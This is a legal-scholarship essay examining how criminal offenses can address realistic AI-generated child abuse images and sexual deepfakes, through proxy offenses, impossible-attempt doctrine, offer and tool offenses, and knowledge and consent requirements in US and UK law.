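Hessick also shows that the possession offense for *real* images already works partly as a proxy for undetected abuse. The maximum federal sentence for receiving such images rose from ten years in 1990 to 15 in 1996 and 20 in 2003, when Congress added a five-year minimum. Possessors risk this sentence too, because they must have received the images they have. By 2011, thirty states had also raised their penalties for possession. Hessick traces part of this rise to an assumption that people who possess such images are also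 abusing children undetected, which she argues the evidence does not support. A ban on realistic images with the same sentences adds the assumption that a lifelike image is probably real.

### When a proxy offense is worth its costs

Bystranowski and Mungan are economists as well as legal scholars in their method, and they ask whether a proxy offense prevents more harm than it causes. In their model, a ban with a sentence of severity *s* is worthwhile if

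γ[H(0) − (1 − p)H(s)] > (1 − γ)B(s) + (σs + k)[γc(s) + (1 − γ)b(s)]

The left side is the harm the ban avoids. γ is the share of people inclined to commit the target wrong. H(0) is the average harm they do without the ban, H(s) is the average harm they do when the ban deters some of them, and p is the extra chance that police stop a crime before it happens. On the right, B(s) is what innocent people lose by giving up the banned conduct. The rest is the cost of punishment. Each punished person costs a fixed amount k, which covers things like searches and legal proceedings, plus σ for each unit of sentence. c(s) is the share of would-be offenders who are punished, and b(s) is the share of everyone else who is punished.

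For realistic images, if the 1,000 possessors are the whole population, γ is 0.3 and c and b are both 0.95. Bystranowski and Mungan expect c to be larger than b, because enforcement normally catches criminals more often than other people. An offense defined by appearance cannot distinguish the two groups when everyone in them has realistic images, so the state pays to punish 950 people to reach 285 criminals. The preventive benefit p is probably also small, because removing an element of the offense mostly helps after a crime has occurred.

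Supporters of the ban can argue, much as Justice O'Connor did in 2002, that B is zero because nobody loses anything of value by giving up such images. In that case, the ban is worthwhile whenever the abuse it prevents outweighs the harm of the punishments. Nobody has measured how much abuse it prevents, so the model can't be used to decide whether the ban is worthwhile. The model also treats a year in prison as equally harmful whether the prisoner is guilty or innocent, so a ban could pass this test while punishing hundreds of people who, in Alexander and Ferzan's view, deserve no punishment.

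Bystranowski and Mungan suggest reducing the harm to innocent people with an affirmative defense. An official accused of accepting a gift could show that he gave no favor in return. A standard of proof below reasonable doubt would let many innocent defendants clear themselves, while guilty ones would still find it hard. Suppose 200 of the 665 people in the example generated their own images and kept the prompts. They could prove that no real child was involved. That would leave 465 convictions of people with only synthetic images, still almost three for every additional guilty person. Bystranowski and Mungan recognize that a defense does little good if even innocent defendants are unlikely to have the evidence, and people who downloaded their files from strangers have this problem.

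### Look-alikes in wildlife law

Wildlife inspectors also have to enforce bans on things they can't tell apart from legal ones. The US Endangered Species Act lets the government treat an unprotected species as if it were endangered or threatened because of its *similarity of appearance* to a protected one. The government must find that:

- the two species look so alike, at the point where officers have to judge, that the officers would have substantial difficulty telling them apart;
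- this difficulty is an additional threat to the protected species; and
- treating the look-alike as protected will substantially help enforcement and further the purposes of the Act.

The American alligator had recovered by 1987, but the Fish and Wildlife Service still lists it as threatened because its skin resembles that of endangered crocodiles. Hunters can sell alligator skins as long as they carry official tags. In 2010 the Service also listed the shovelnose sturgeon because it looks like the endangered pallid sturgeon, but restricted only commercial fishing in waters where both species live.

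Ivory laws go further. New York's 2014 ban on selling elephant ivory also covers mammoth ivory, although mammoths are extinct. Britain's Ivory Act 2018 bans most dealing in elephant ivory of any age, because traders can pass off new ivory as antique. Its exemptions include certain small portraits painted before 1918 and sales to some museums. Breaking the ban carries a maximum sentence of five years. People who already own ivory may keep it.

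These laws show that punishing harmless trade to protect something else can be reasonable. An alligator hunter has little reason to object to tagging his catch. A legislature could apply the same three conditions to images, but they would be harder to meet than they appear. Investigators do have substantial difficulty telling some images apart by eye, but the condition about that difficulty concerns an officer who must decide on the spot while inspecting a crate. Detectives and prosecutors usually have months, and they can search devices, message records and databases of known victims.

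The second condition would be the hardest to meet, because the government would have to show that the difficulty of telling synthetic images from real ones puts children at additional risk, not just that it inconveniences prosecutors. Evidence that abusers had escaped conviction, or that police had failed to find children because they lost time on synthetic images, would count, but there is still little of it. The third condition is easier, since an offense defined by appearance plainly helps prosecutors. An agency can remove a look-alike species from the list if inspectors get a better test, whereas the findings Congress made about synthetic images in 2003 are still the basis of the law.

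Even if all the conditions were met, differences in punishment and free speech would limit the comparison with the Endangered Species Act. Knowingly violating the Act carries at most a year in prison, compared with a usual maximum of ten years for possessing an "indistinguishable" image. People who violate the Act also don't usually have to register as sex offenders.

Selling ivory is not speech, but displaying it can be, and courts have treated the two differently under the same ivory law. New York barred antique dealers from displaying in their shops ivory that they could lawfully sell only outside the state. In *Art and Antique Dealers League of America v. Seggos* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that this restriction violated the First Amendment. The state could keep its ban on sales, but it needed a stronger justification for restricting display. A law that bans an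 image itself resembles the sales ban much less than the display rule does. The wildlife conditions better fit a law against selling or sharing *obscene* synthetic images, because the First Amendment does not protect that trade. But the government can already ban it, so legislators gain little from the analogy.

### Husak's limits on criminal law

A ban that fails as a proxy may still be justified if the conduct deserves punishment in its own right. In *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2022), Douglas Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers University, considers three principles that might limit what a state may punish. He finds the first, that the conduct must be wrong, the most compelling, because a conviction condemns people and it makes no sense to condemn somebody who has done nothing wrong.

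The second principle, that the conduct must cause harm or the ban must prevent it, seems to favor people who possess synthetic images, but Husak doubts that it does. Philosophers disagree about what harm is, and the principle is hard to reconcile with laws that almost everyone accepts, such as those against cruelty to animals and desecrating corpses. Opponents of the ban who argue only that no child was harmed therefore have to explain why the state may punish somebody for mutilating a dead body. They can reply that a corpse was once a person, with relatives who care what happens to it, and that an invented child has no such relatives.

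Husak's third principle is that criminal law should cover only serious offenses. It concerns small offenses such as fare evasion, but the related idea of proportionate punishment matters here, because someone can think synthetic images are wrong without thinking they are as wrong as records of abuse.

On a stricter view, criminal law should punish only violations of somebody's rights. Cavedon (2026) argues that people who hold this view can still support banning the possession of child pornography. The argument is easiest to make when the image shows a real child, since she has an obvious interest in strangers not viewing her abuse. Extending it to wholly synthetic images would require some other victim, such as a child to whom an abuser shows the images.

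Husak also warns that a state can criminalize too little. If realistic synthetic images do enough harm of their own, a country that leaves them legal is failing to punish a real wrong, whatever its reasons. Better evidence about the images' effects could therefore change the judgment about the 665.

### Who gets charged

William Stuntz, a law professor, explained why legislatures keep passing broad offenses whether or not philosophers approve. In a 2001 article discussed by Husak and by Bystranowski and Mungan, he argued that these offenses help prosecutors, who have fewer elements to prove, and legislators, who get credit for being tough on crime. One way to write such an offense is to take a crime with elements A, B and C and drop C because it is hard to prove. If C was what made the conduct wrong, the new offense covers innocent people. Stuntz was more worried that once the law covers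 far more people than the state can prosecute, prosecutors decide who is a criminal under statutes that only authorize their choices.

Limited resources make this worse. Suppose prosecutors can handle only 200 of the 1,000 cases. If they first take the 120 in which they can prove a real child and choose the other 80 at random from the rest, they will prosecute about 136 people with images of real abuse. If they instead take cases as they come in, because the new offense makes all of them equally easy to win, they will prosecute about 60. An offense that is easier to prove could then lead to fewer prosecutions of people with images of real abuse.

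Federal prosecutors have not tested the "indistinguishable" definition, so their obscenity cases are the best guide to how they would use a ban on realistic images. They accused Prater, Koppenhaver and Anderegg of more than possessing synthetic images. The sample is small, and probably unrepresentative because the Justice Department publicizes the cases it considers successes.

Husak thinks the law as officials apply it matters more than the law as written. Federal fraud statutes are very broad, for example, but prosecutors and courts hesitate to punish people who did not realize they were deceiving anyone. A defender of the ban could argue that officials would show similar restraint with realistic images. But that restraint depends on who holds office, and defendants cannot rely on it at trial. Prosecutors can also use a charge that is easy to prove to obtain guilty pleas. A man who insists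 that his images are synthetic may have a good defense to one charge but none to another that carries the same sentence.

### Teenagers

Authorities have already used laws meant for adults who exploit children against the children those laws protect. Hessick cites a 2009 news report of a 14-year-old girl charged with child pornography after she posted nude pictures of herself online.

Such arrests were uncommon but not isolated. In 2012, Janis Wolak, David Finkelhor and Kimberly Mitchell estimated from a national survey that US police agencies had handled about 3,500 cases of sexual images made by minors in 2008 and 2009. About two-thirds involved an adult or some malicious or abusive conduct by a minor. In the remaining cases, teenagers had done nothing worse than make or share the pictures. Police used their discretion in these cases but still made an arrest in 18% of them. Few of the teenagers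 had to register as sex offenders.

These figures predate generative AI and concern real photographs, but they suggest what could happen under a broader offense. A ban on realistic images would cover a 15-year-old who asks an image generator for a nude picture of an imaginary person his own age, even though no real child would be involved. The reasons it is wrong for an adult to seek out such pictures apply less strongly to him, or not at all.

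Legislatures can more easily exempt teenagers who photograph themselves than adults whose images show no real child. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a 17-year-old who had sent a sexual photograph of himself to an adult woman, because the statute contained no exception for minors who photograph themselves. Two years later the state legislature changed the law to exempt them. Age is easy to prove, so an exemption for teenagers hardly hinders prosecutors. An exemption for adults whose images show no real child would again make cases depend on whether the child is real, which the ban was supposed to avoid.

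## Offenses built on belief, offers or tools instead of the image

Even when prosecutors cannot prove that the child in an image exists, they may be able to prove that the man who downloaded it believed she did. He may have told another collector so, or refused to pay a seller who sent him a generated image. Legislatures can base offenses on that belief, on offers to trade images of real abuse, or on tools for making synthetic ones. Prosecutors then do not have to prove that the child exists, and nobody is guilty merely because an image looks real.

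### Impossible attempts

A diner who takes her own umbrella, believing it is a stranger's, has stolen nothing, but in England and most American states she is guilty of attempted theft. Under the Model Penal Code, courts judge an attempt by the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Her mistake has to be about the facts, not the law. If she takes a newspaper she knows is free, wrongly thinking that doing so is a crime, she has not attempted any crime.

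By the same rule, a man who downloads a wholly synthetic image believing it shows a real child attempts to possess CSAM. Jurors do not have to decide whether the child exists, because in federal court they can convict someone of an attempt even if he may have completed the crime. A juror who thinks an image is only 60% likely to be real, but is sure the accused believed it was, must vote to acquit him of possession but can vote to convict him of attempted possession. Federal law sets the same prison terms for both.

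Courts have not always accepted this rule. In *People v. Jaffe* (1906), New York's highest court overturned the conviction of a man who had tried to buy cloth he believed was stolen, because the owner had already recovered it. Britain's House of Lords ruled similarly in 1985 for a woman who believed her video recorder was stolen, but overruled itself a year later.

One objection to the rule is that jurors may misjudge what a defendant was thinking. A woman carrying her own umbrella looks innocent, so the case against her depends on her thoughts. In *United States v. Oviedo* (1976), a man sold an undercover agent a legal substance that he called heroin. He said he had known it was not heroin and was cheating the buyer. The Fifth Circuit overturned his conviction for attempted distribution because his acts, considered apart from his thoughts, did not mark his conduct as criminal.

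The legal theorist George Fletcher raised a different objection in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978). He argued that a mistaken belief is part of what someone is trying to do only if learning the truth would give him a good reason to act differently. The buyer in *Jaffe* would presumably have been happy with cheap cloth that nobody had stolen, so he was not trying to buy *stolen* cloth. On this view, a collector who insists on images of real abuse is attempting to possess them, but one who would be just as satisfied with a synthetic image is not.

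Fletcher's test captures a real difference between the two collectors, but it seems too lenient on the second, who went ahead believing that a child had been abused to make the picture. A better reason for caution is that as synthetic images spread, fewer collectors will have a clear belief about whether an image is real. Attempt generally requires belief, so merely suspecting that an image is real would usually not be enough.

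### Offering or requesting real images

The PROTECT Act of 2003 made it a crime to knowingly advertise, promote, present, distribute or solicit material as child pornography, punishable by five to 20 years in prison. For this offense, child pornography means an obscene image of a minor, real or invented, or any sexually explicit image of a real minor. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the material fits either description, or even that it exists, so the offense also covers a seller who lies about having such material.

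Michael Williams offered an undercover Secret Service agent in an internet chat room pictures of his young daughter in trade, then posted a link to seven sexual images of real children. He pleaded guilty to the new offense and to possession, and received concurrent five-year sentences. Because his own images were not synthetic, he argued that the new offense would punish too much protected speech by other people.

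In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the federal offense of offering or requesting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Justice Scalia wrote that the First Amendment does not protect offers to provide or obtain something illegal, whether or not money changes hands. An internet user who asks an undercover officer for CSAM is therefore guilty even if the officer has none, and a seller who advertises synthetic images as real CSAM is guilty too.

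| What the accused had in mind | What his words or actions must show |
| --- | --- |
| He believed the material was child pornography | A reasonable person would understand that he believed it |
| He intended somebody else to believe it was | Nothing more, although a plain sales pitch is the usual proof of intent |

A private belief is therefore not enough, and neither is a careless description that misleads a listener. The lower court had worried about a proud grandparent who sends an email titled "Good pics of kids in bed" with a photograph of sleeping toddlers. Scalia answered that no reasonable juror could convict on those facts. He accepted that belief may be hard to prove in other cases but thought the reasonable-doubt standard dealt with this problem.

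The lower court had also objected that the offense punishes people who are wrong about what they are trading. Scalia relied on the rule that people can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts made the crime impossible to complete. He thought Congress could obviously punish somebody for trying to acquire secret defense documents that turn out to be fakes.

Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, agreed with the majority about offers that do not refer to any existing picture but disagreed about offers of a particular image. He argued that a would-be killer whose pistol contains blanks fails to do what he planned, while someone who sells a synthetic image succeeds, and the First Amendment protects that image if it is not obscene. The majority pointed out that a dealer who sells baking powder, thinking it is cocaine, is guilty of an attempt. Souter replied that the Constitution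 does not protect baking powder, so punishing the dealer puts no protected speech at risk.

Souter predicted that prosecutors would stop charging people with selling child pornography, a charge that requires a real child, and would charge them with offering it instead, leaving *Free Speech Coalition* with little practical effect. Scalia answered that synthetic material would remain available "so long as it is offered and sought as such." That assurance covers only images that are not obscene, because the offense also applies to offers of obscene images of invented children.

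Scalia's argument is stronger. The law struck down in 2002 made people guilty because of how an image looked, whereas the 2003 offense requires prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused believed he was trading in images of real abuse or wanted someone else to believe it. Souter's prediction has not come true, judging by the recent trials of Prater and Koppenhaver, in which prosecutors still charged images of real children as child pornography. But he was right that the offer offense lets prosecutors avoid having to prove that an image shows a real child. They have had little need for it so far, but that could change if it becomes harder to prove that the children in images are real.

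Souter also doubted that Congress had needed the offense. Of the defendants in the 1,209 federal child pornography cases that ended in 2006, 95.1% were convicted, and only 0.4% went to trial and avoided conviction. The Justice Department had given Congress three examples of prosecutions supposedly frustrated by claims that the images were synthetic, but Souter found that no judge or jury in those cases had acquitted anyone for that reason. The one partial acquittal, in New Mexico, occurred because the government had offered no evidence that the children in the images at issue were real. But his objection depended partly on the evidence available in 2008, and he wrote that he would be willing to reexamine *Ferber* if technology left no other effective way to stop people from exploiting children.

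### Stings with invented minors

Police have long relied on the rule about impossible attempts to catch adults who arrange to meet children for sex. An officer poses as a child online, and the suspect is guilty of attempting to entice a minor even though no minor exists. Defendants often say they thought they were talking to an adult playing a role. The officer can weaken that defense by stating an age early and keeping a record of the conversation. Someone who downloads a file from a website may never have discussed whether the child in it is real, so prosecutors will find it harder to prove what he believed.

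Stings have also exposed a problem with sentencing. In 2020 an FBI agent whose dating-app profile gave her age as 18 exchanged messages with Charles Christopher and then told him she was 15. A 23-year-old woman played the girl on a video call, and agents arrested Christopher when he drove to meet her. He pleaded guilty to attempted enticement, which carries at least ten years. Because he was already a registered sex offender, prosecutors had added a charge under 18 U.S.C. § 2260A, which imposes ten more years for committing certain felonies "involving a minor." He received 12 years for the attempt, ten under section 2260A, and two for violating his supervised release.

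In *Christopher v. United States* (2025), the Seventh Circuit had to decide whether a crime can involve a minor under section 2260A when everyone the defendant dealt with was an adult. According to the petition for Supreme Court review filed by his lawyers, Harawa and Murphy, the judges accepted that "involve" can mean to require as a necessary accompaniment, which would put his offense outside the law. They instead chose the definition "to relate closely," which covers an attempt to entice someone he believed was a minor. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had already reached the same result, but a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania had ruled the other way in *United States v. Dahl* (2015), pointing out that the enticement statute mentions attempts and section 2260A does not.

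Harawa and Murphy did not dispute the conviction for attempted enticement. They argued that courts should resolve reasonable doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, a principle called the *rule of lenity*. The Seventh Circuit had limited the rule to "grievous" ambiguity and found none.

The government can fairly argue that Christopher was as dangerous as a man who messaged a real 15-year-old. But Congress wrote "involving a minor," which could easily be read to require a real minor. The dispute matters for synthetic images because the felonies listed in section 2260A include the obscenity offense charged in *Anderegg*. Prosecutors could argue that an obscene picture of an invented child also relates closely to a minor, and ask for ten more years for a registered offender. The better answer is that the Seventh Circuit was considering a man who believed the child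 was real, but its definition does not clearly contain that limit. A legislature that punishes attempts on invented victims should state whether the extra penalties for crimes involving real victims also apply.

### Tools for making abuse images

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The thing can be a program, electronic data or a service. Because the offense covers the tool itself, prosecutors do not need to prove that anyone has used it. They also do not need to prove that any child exists, because the images include lifelike pseudo-photographs and the less realistic "prohibited images".

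The section does not state a mental element. People accused of possessing, supplying or offering a generator have a defense if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Those accused of possession also have a defense if they prove that they received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People who made or adapted the generator cannot use either defense, presumably because the offense already requires making or adapting something for this use. Any accused person has a defense if they prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime, and there are defenses for the intelligence services and the online safety regulator, Ofcom. Internet providers are exempt if they merely transmit a user's data, or if they store it without knowing what it is and remove it promptly once they know.

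Requiring the accused to prove that he did not know raises the problem British judges faced in *Lambert*, the case of the man with cocaine in his bag. They could again read "prove" as requiring him only to offer some evidence.

The same Act contains an offense for tools that make fake intimate images of people, often called nudification apps.

| | Generators of child abuse images | Generators of fake intimate images |
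| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Making, adapting, supplying or offering, but not possessing |
| How prosecutors prove the tool's purpose | Someone made or adapted it for creating such images | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defense, which the accused must prove | Did not know or have cause to suspect (not open to makers) | Took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown |
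| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since June 29, 2026 |

In late August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72, the ban on possessing AI models that can create abuse images, as not in force. The Act leaves the section's start date to the Home Secretary. *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), an article from the British youth justice center YJLC, gave June 29 as the expected start date, but only some of the Act started that day, as the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. Police do have guidance on the offense for nudification apps, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

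A tool offense avoids the question of which images are real, but prosecutors have to prove what the tool is for. That should be easy if offenders trained the generator on pictures of known victims, or if its seller advertised it for making abuse images. It is harder if the program makes adult pornography and will also make abuse images on request. The offense probably does not cover an ordinary image generator that somebody misuses, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

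If police find an adapted generator on a man's laptop, the images stored with it are more likely to be synthetic, which makes it harder to prove that any of them shows a real child. Prosecutors can still convict him of having the generator where that is itself an offense.

### Removing marks and failing to label

Some generators attach a *provenance mark* to their output, such as data in the file or an invisible watermark, to record that AI produced it. A law can punish people for removing the mark, whatever the image shows. Under American copyright law, a person who knowingly removes an author's name or other copyright information from a work to aid infringement similarly faces up to five years in prison if he acted willfully and for profit. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019, which did not pass, would have required labels on deepfakes and set the same maximum sentence for removing them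 with certain harmful intentions, such as humiliating somebody with sexual content.

Proving that an image ever had a provenance mark is difficult. Licensed gun makers have to put a serial number on every gun, and removing it usually leaves traces on the metal. But an image without a provenance mark may have come from a generator that doesn't add one, or may have lost its mark when somebody uploaded it to a social network. Unless investigators find the original or the accused's messages about it, the missing mark does not prove that the accused removed it.

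Labeling laws require the person who publishes synthetic content to disclose that it is synthetic. In 2024 Florida made it a misdemeanor to leave the required notice off certain political advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing something that did not happen. Most labeling rules, including those in the European Union's AI Act, rely on fines instead of criminal penalties. Prosecutors still have to prove that the content is synthetic, so a labeling offense does not help when that is in doubt. Its advantage is that prosecutors may not have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed.

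For abuse images, false marks are more dangerous than missing ones. Someone with a photograph of real abuse could add a mark saying that AI made it, just as the Senate Judiciary Committee feared in 2003 that offenders would attach false disclaimers. China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, forbid both forging and removing labels. Making it a crime to forge a mark on an abuse image would punish attempts to hide a real child from investigators, but prosecutors would have to prove that the image was not synthetic.

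### The person who knows the image is synthetic

These offenses treat a man who is mistaken about an image very differently from one who generated it himself.

| Offense | Downloads a synthetic image, believing the child is real | Generates a synthetic image, knows it shows nobody, and keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted possession | Guilty | Not guilty |
| US offer offense | Guilty if he asked for it as real | Not guilty |
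| UK tool offense, once in force | Not guilty, unless he has such a tool | Guilty only if he has a tool made or adapted for this |
| Removing marks or failing to label | Not guilty | Usually not guilty, because he publishes nothing and has no reason to remove a mark |

In England the man who generated the image is guilty anyway, because making or possessing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is a crime. American prosecutors can still charge him with producing the image if it is obscene, so he avoids liability only if it is not obscene and has no connection to a real child.

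Whether belief-based offenses should cover a defendant who did not believe that anyone had been abused to make the image depends on the purpose of those offenses. If they exist to punish people who seek out records of real abuse, they should not cover him, and convicting him would not help to protect a child in the image. If legislators think that synthetic images do harm of their own, for instance because abusers show them to children, they should create a separate offense that addresses that harm and has its own sentence. Convicting him of an attempt instead would punish him for a belief he did not have.

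The law leaves a more troubling gap when a man downloads an image from a stranger, thinks the child may be real, and doesn't care. Prosecutors cannot convict him of possession without proving that the child is real, or of attempt if he never decided whether she was. He is more blameworthy than the man who generated his own image, because he was willing to keep a record of a child's abuse. A legislature could make it an offense to take that risk. But in *Williams* the Supreme Court approved punishing people for what they believed or wanted others to believe, and did not say whether the First Amendment allows punishing someone who merely suspected that a synthetic image was real.

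## Intent and knowledge in laws on deepfakes and intimate images

The difference between suspecting and knowing also matters in laws on deepfakes. People debating these laws often treat "intent" as one requirement when it can mean three. If a man forwards a clip that appears to show a colleague undressing, prosecutors might have to prove that he knew whether the clip was genuine or generated, that he knew she had not agreed to its circulation, or that he wanted to hurt her. He may know the clip is fake and forward it because he finds it funny, or believe it is genuine and forward it to get her fired.

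Realistic fakes make it much harder to prove what a defendant knew about a clip's origin, but they have less effect on proving what the defendant knew about the depicted person's consent or wanted to happen to that person.

### Knowing that the child is real

In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the federal law against trading in sexual films of minors requires knowledge that a performer was a minor. A video company and its owner had been prosecuted for trading in films that Traci Lords made before she turned 18. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped or received a sexual film if its production involved a minor. Grammatically, "knowingly" seemed to apply only to the shipping or receiving, and the Ninth Circuit read it that way and held the law unconstitutional. Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that, on that reading, a shop that returned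 a customer's developed film without looking at it could be guilty. He relied on a presumption that a mental element applies to each fact that separates innocent conduct from a crime. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought the Court had rewritten the statute.

In the Supreme Court's 1994 decision, the performer's age separated legal from illegal conduct. After *Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the child's existence did too, because a film that showed no real child might be legal. The judge in *Reilly* drew that conclusion within months, and Judge Faith Hochberg drew it again in *United States v. Marchand*, reading the two Supreme Court decisions together. In *United States v. Pabon-Cruz* (2003), in the Southern District of New York, the defendant also argued that he had to know the children were real and that the government had not proved he did. The court upheld the verdict. As *Marchand*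 describes the ruling, jurors could infer from the look and number of the pictures that he had not thought they were all computer-generated.

Judge Hochberg tried Anthony Marchand, who ran a hospital pathology laboratory, without a jury. She found that at least 19 of the 35 charged images showed real children, then considered seven kinds of evidence to decide whether he knew this. Most of these kinds of evidence would prove much less about a file downloaded this year.

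| Evidence in *Marchand* | How it pointed to knowledge | What it would show about a recent download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance of the images | All looked like photographs, and the sample computer-made figures did not | Very little |
| Number of images | An artist could hardly have made so many without an error | Very little |
| Number and identity of the websites | He used many unrelated sites, and none that he thought was devoted to synthetic images | Something, if investigators know what the sites carry |
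| Language on the websites | Some sites described their material as illegal | Something, though synthetic images are also illegal in many countries |
| How he viewed and stored the files | He sorted them into folders | That he knew what they depicted, but not that he thought the children existed |
| His own state of mind | He told agents that he had altered some images, which implied that the others were genuine | As much as it did then |
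| Technology and skill needed | Nobody showed that software could make such pictures | It now helps the defense |

Hochberg also relied on *willful blindness*, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. The accused must himself have been aware of a high probability that the images showed real children. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have been aware of this, or that the accused was foolish or careless. Hochberg found that Marchand either knew the truth or had deliberately ignored it.

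Willful blindness will be hard to prove against someone who downloads a single file from a mixed supply. If one realistic image in five shows a real child, a man who knows this is aware of a 20% chance, which is not a high probability. He also has not avoided the truth if he could not have found it by looking. If he is instead aware of a 90% chance and refuses to read the page that lists the file's source, the doctrine still applies as it did in 2004.

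A person can know that an image is real even when generated images look the same. Criminal law does not require certainty for knowledge, and people know most things because somebody told them or because they know where something came from. A collector can know that the child in an image is real because he has met her, because he has had the file since 2015, or because the man who abused her sent it to him. Prosecutors will have to prove this knowledge from messages, payments and dates, with much less help from the images themselves.

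Knowledge is harder to assess when a defendant has a large collection. Hochberg asked whether Marchand knew that *at least one* of his images showed a real child. A man with 5,000 files from a hundred sources may be practically certain that some show real children without being able to say which. If prosecutors prove that a particular image is real, a court would have to decide whether his general certainty counts as knowledge about that image. *Marchand* suggests that it can, but more than half of the images charged in that case were proven real.

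### Knowing that nobody consented

When a fake depicts an adult, prosecutors can usually prove the absence of consent easily, because the person shown can testify that they did not agree to it. If the accused made the fake himself, prosecutors can also show fairly easily that he did not believe the person had consented, since few people who put a colleague's photograph into an app can plausibly claim they thought the colleague approved.

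Someone who only forwards a fake may have a better excuse than its maker. A lifelike clip with a studio logo looks like commercial pornography, and a person who believes it is will assume that the performer agreed to its release. If the face belongs to a schoolteacher who has never made such a film, that person's mistake about the clip's origin causes the mistake about consent.

English law asks whether the accused *reasonably* believed that the person depicted consented. This is a negligence standard, since an honest but careless belief is no defense. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which covers making fakes, requires courts to consider any steps the accused took to find out whether the person consented. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the report that shaped the current English offenses, recommended exempting people who share an image they reasonably believe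 was already public with the person's agreement. The prosecution would have to disprove that belief. The exemption was meant for real images, but it fairly accurately describes someone who innocently forwards a convincing fake.

### Why England stopped requiring an intent to cause distress

In 2015 Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to disclose a private sexual image without consent, but only if the person who disclosed it intended to cause distress. The offense excluded images altered to make them sexual, so it did not cover deepfakes. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, began reviewing this law in 2019 and in July 2022 recommended replacing it.

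The Commission objected to the intent requirement because people share such images for many reasons, including as a joke, for money, in exchange for other images, to gain status, or for no clear reason, and the person shown suffers anyway. It also objected that the requirement blocked prosecutions, since even someone who admitted sharing an image without consent would avoid prosecution if nobody could prove he did so to cause distress. The Commission's *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* says that many victims had described cases that failed for this reason. More than 300 people and organizations that responded to its consultation supported an offense without a motive requirement.

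The second reason resembles the argument from proof that US courts rejected for synthetic abuse images, and it would be just as weak on its own. The first reason justifies the English change. If sharing somebody's intimate image without consent is already wrong, intent to cause distress only makes it worse, and a legislature can drop the intent requirement without convicting people who did nothing wrong. Similarly, in the umbrella case from the start, nobody thinks the prosecution should have to prove that the diner wanted to upset the owner.

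The Commission kept intent as a reason for heavier punishment. It proposed a base offense of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do, punishable by up to six months in prison. More serious offenses, with maximums of two or three years, would cover people who acted for sexual gratification or to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, and people who threatened to share an image. *The impact of proposed intimate image abuse offences on domestic violence* argues for adding an intent to control or coerce the victim, because that would better describe what abusive partners do.

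Prosecutors would not have to prove harm either. The Commission thought that requiring proof of harm would cause serious problems of evidence, be hard on victims and prevent successful prosecutions. The law professors McGlynn and Rackley had supported the Commission on this point in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse* (2021). Campaigners also wanted the offense to depend on consent, and the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022) welcomed the change for that reason.

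An offense this broad needs exceptions, because without a motive requirement it could cover a relative who posts a picture of a naked newborn. The Commission excluded that case and images of people who were willingly nude in public. It also proposed a defense of reasonable excuse, which the accused would have to prove. The defense could cover, for example, a journalist whose story of national importance depends on the image.

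In the Online Safety Act 2023, Parliament adopted most of the scheme for sharing, and the new offenses took effect on January 31, 2024. They cover a photograph or film that shows *or appears to show* another person in an intimate state. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove whether the image is genuine or whether the accused thought it was.

The Commission had advised against making it a crime merely to create a fake. Most of the harm it had heard about came from sharing or threats to share. Parliament went further in the 2025 Act and made it an offense to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult. These offenses came into force on February 6, 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the timing to the controversy over people using Grok, the AI system on the social network X, to sexualize photographs. Neither offense requires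 a motive. The maximum sentence is six months, and the accused can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse.

Unlike the sharing offense, the creation offense requires prosecutors to prove that an image is fake. It covers an image that looks like a photograph of the person but "is not, or is not only" one. If police find a lifelike nude picture of a woman on a man's phone, and he says he photographed her with her agreement, her denial may be enough to prove that the picture is fake. Any app he used to make it may also have kept a record.

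### American rulings on motive

American courts had to decide whether the First Amendment requires proof of a malicious motive, a requirement that England has dropped. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota all upheld their states' laws on genuine intimate images, two of which did not require malice.

Vermont's law applies only if the accused intended to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown. In *State v. VanBuren*, a woman had allegedly got into a man's Facebook account and posted nude pictures that another woman had sent him. The Vermont Supreme Court treated the intent requirement as one of the features that made the law narrow enough to survive. (The case itself failed in 2019 because the state could not show that the sender had a reasonable expectation of privacy.)

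The Illinois law does not require malice. Bethany Austin discovered her fiancé's affair through messages and nude pictures of the other woman that appeared on a shared device. After he told relatives that the breakup was Austin's fault, she sent them a letter giving her side, with the messages and four of the pictures. She argued that the state could not punish her without proving malice. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law in *People v. Austin* (2019), reasoning that the other woman lost her privacy whatever Austin's reasons were. Two justices dissented. A year later, in *State v. Casillas*, the Minnesota Supreme Court also upheld a law without a malice requirement, reversing a lower court that had ruled against the law partly for that reason.

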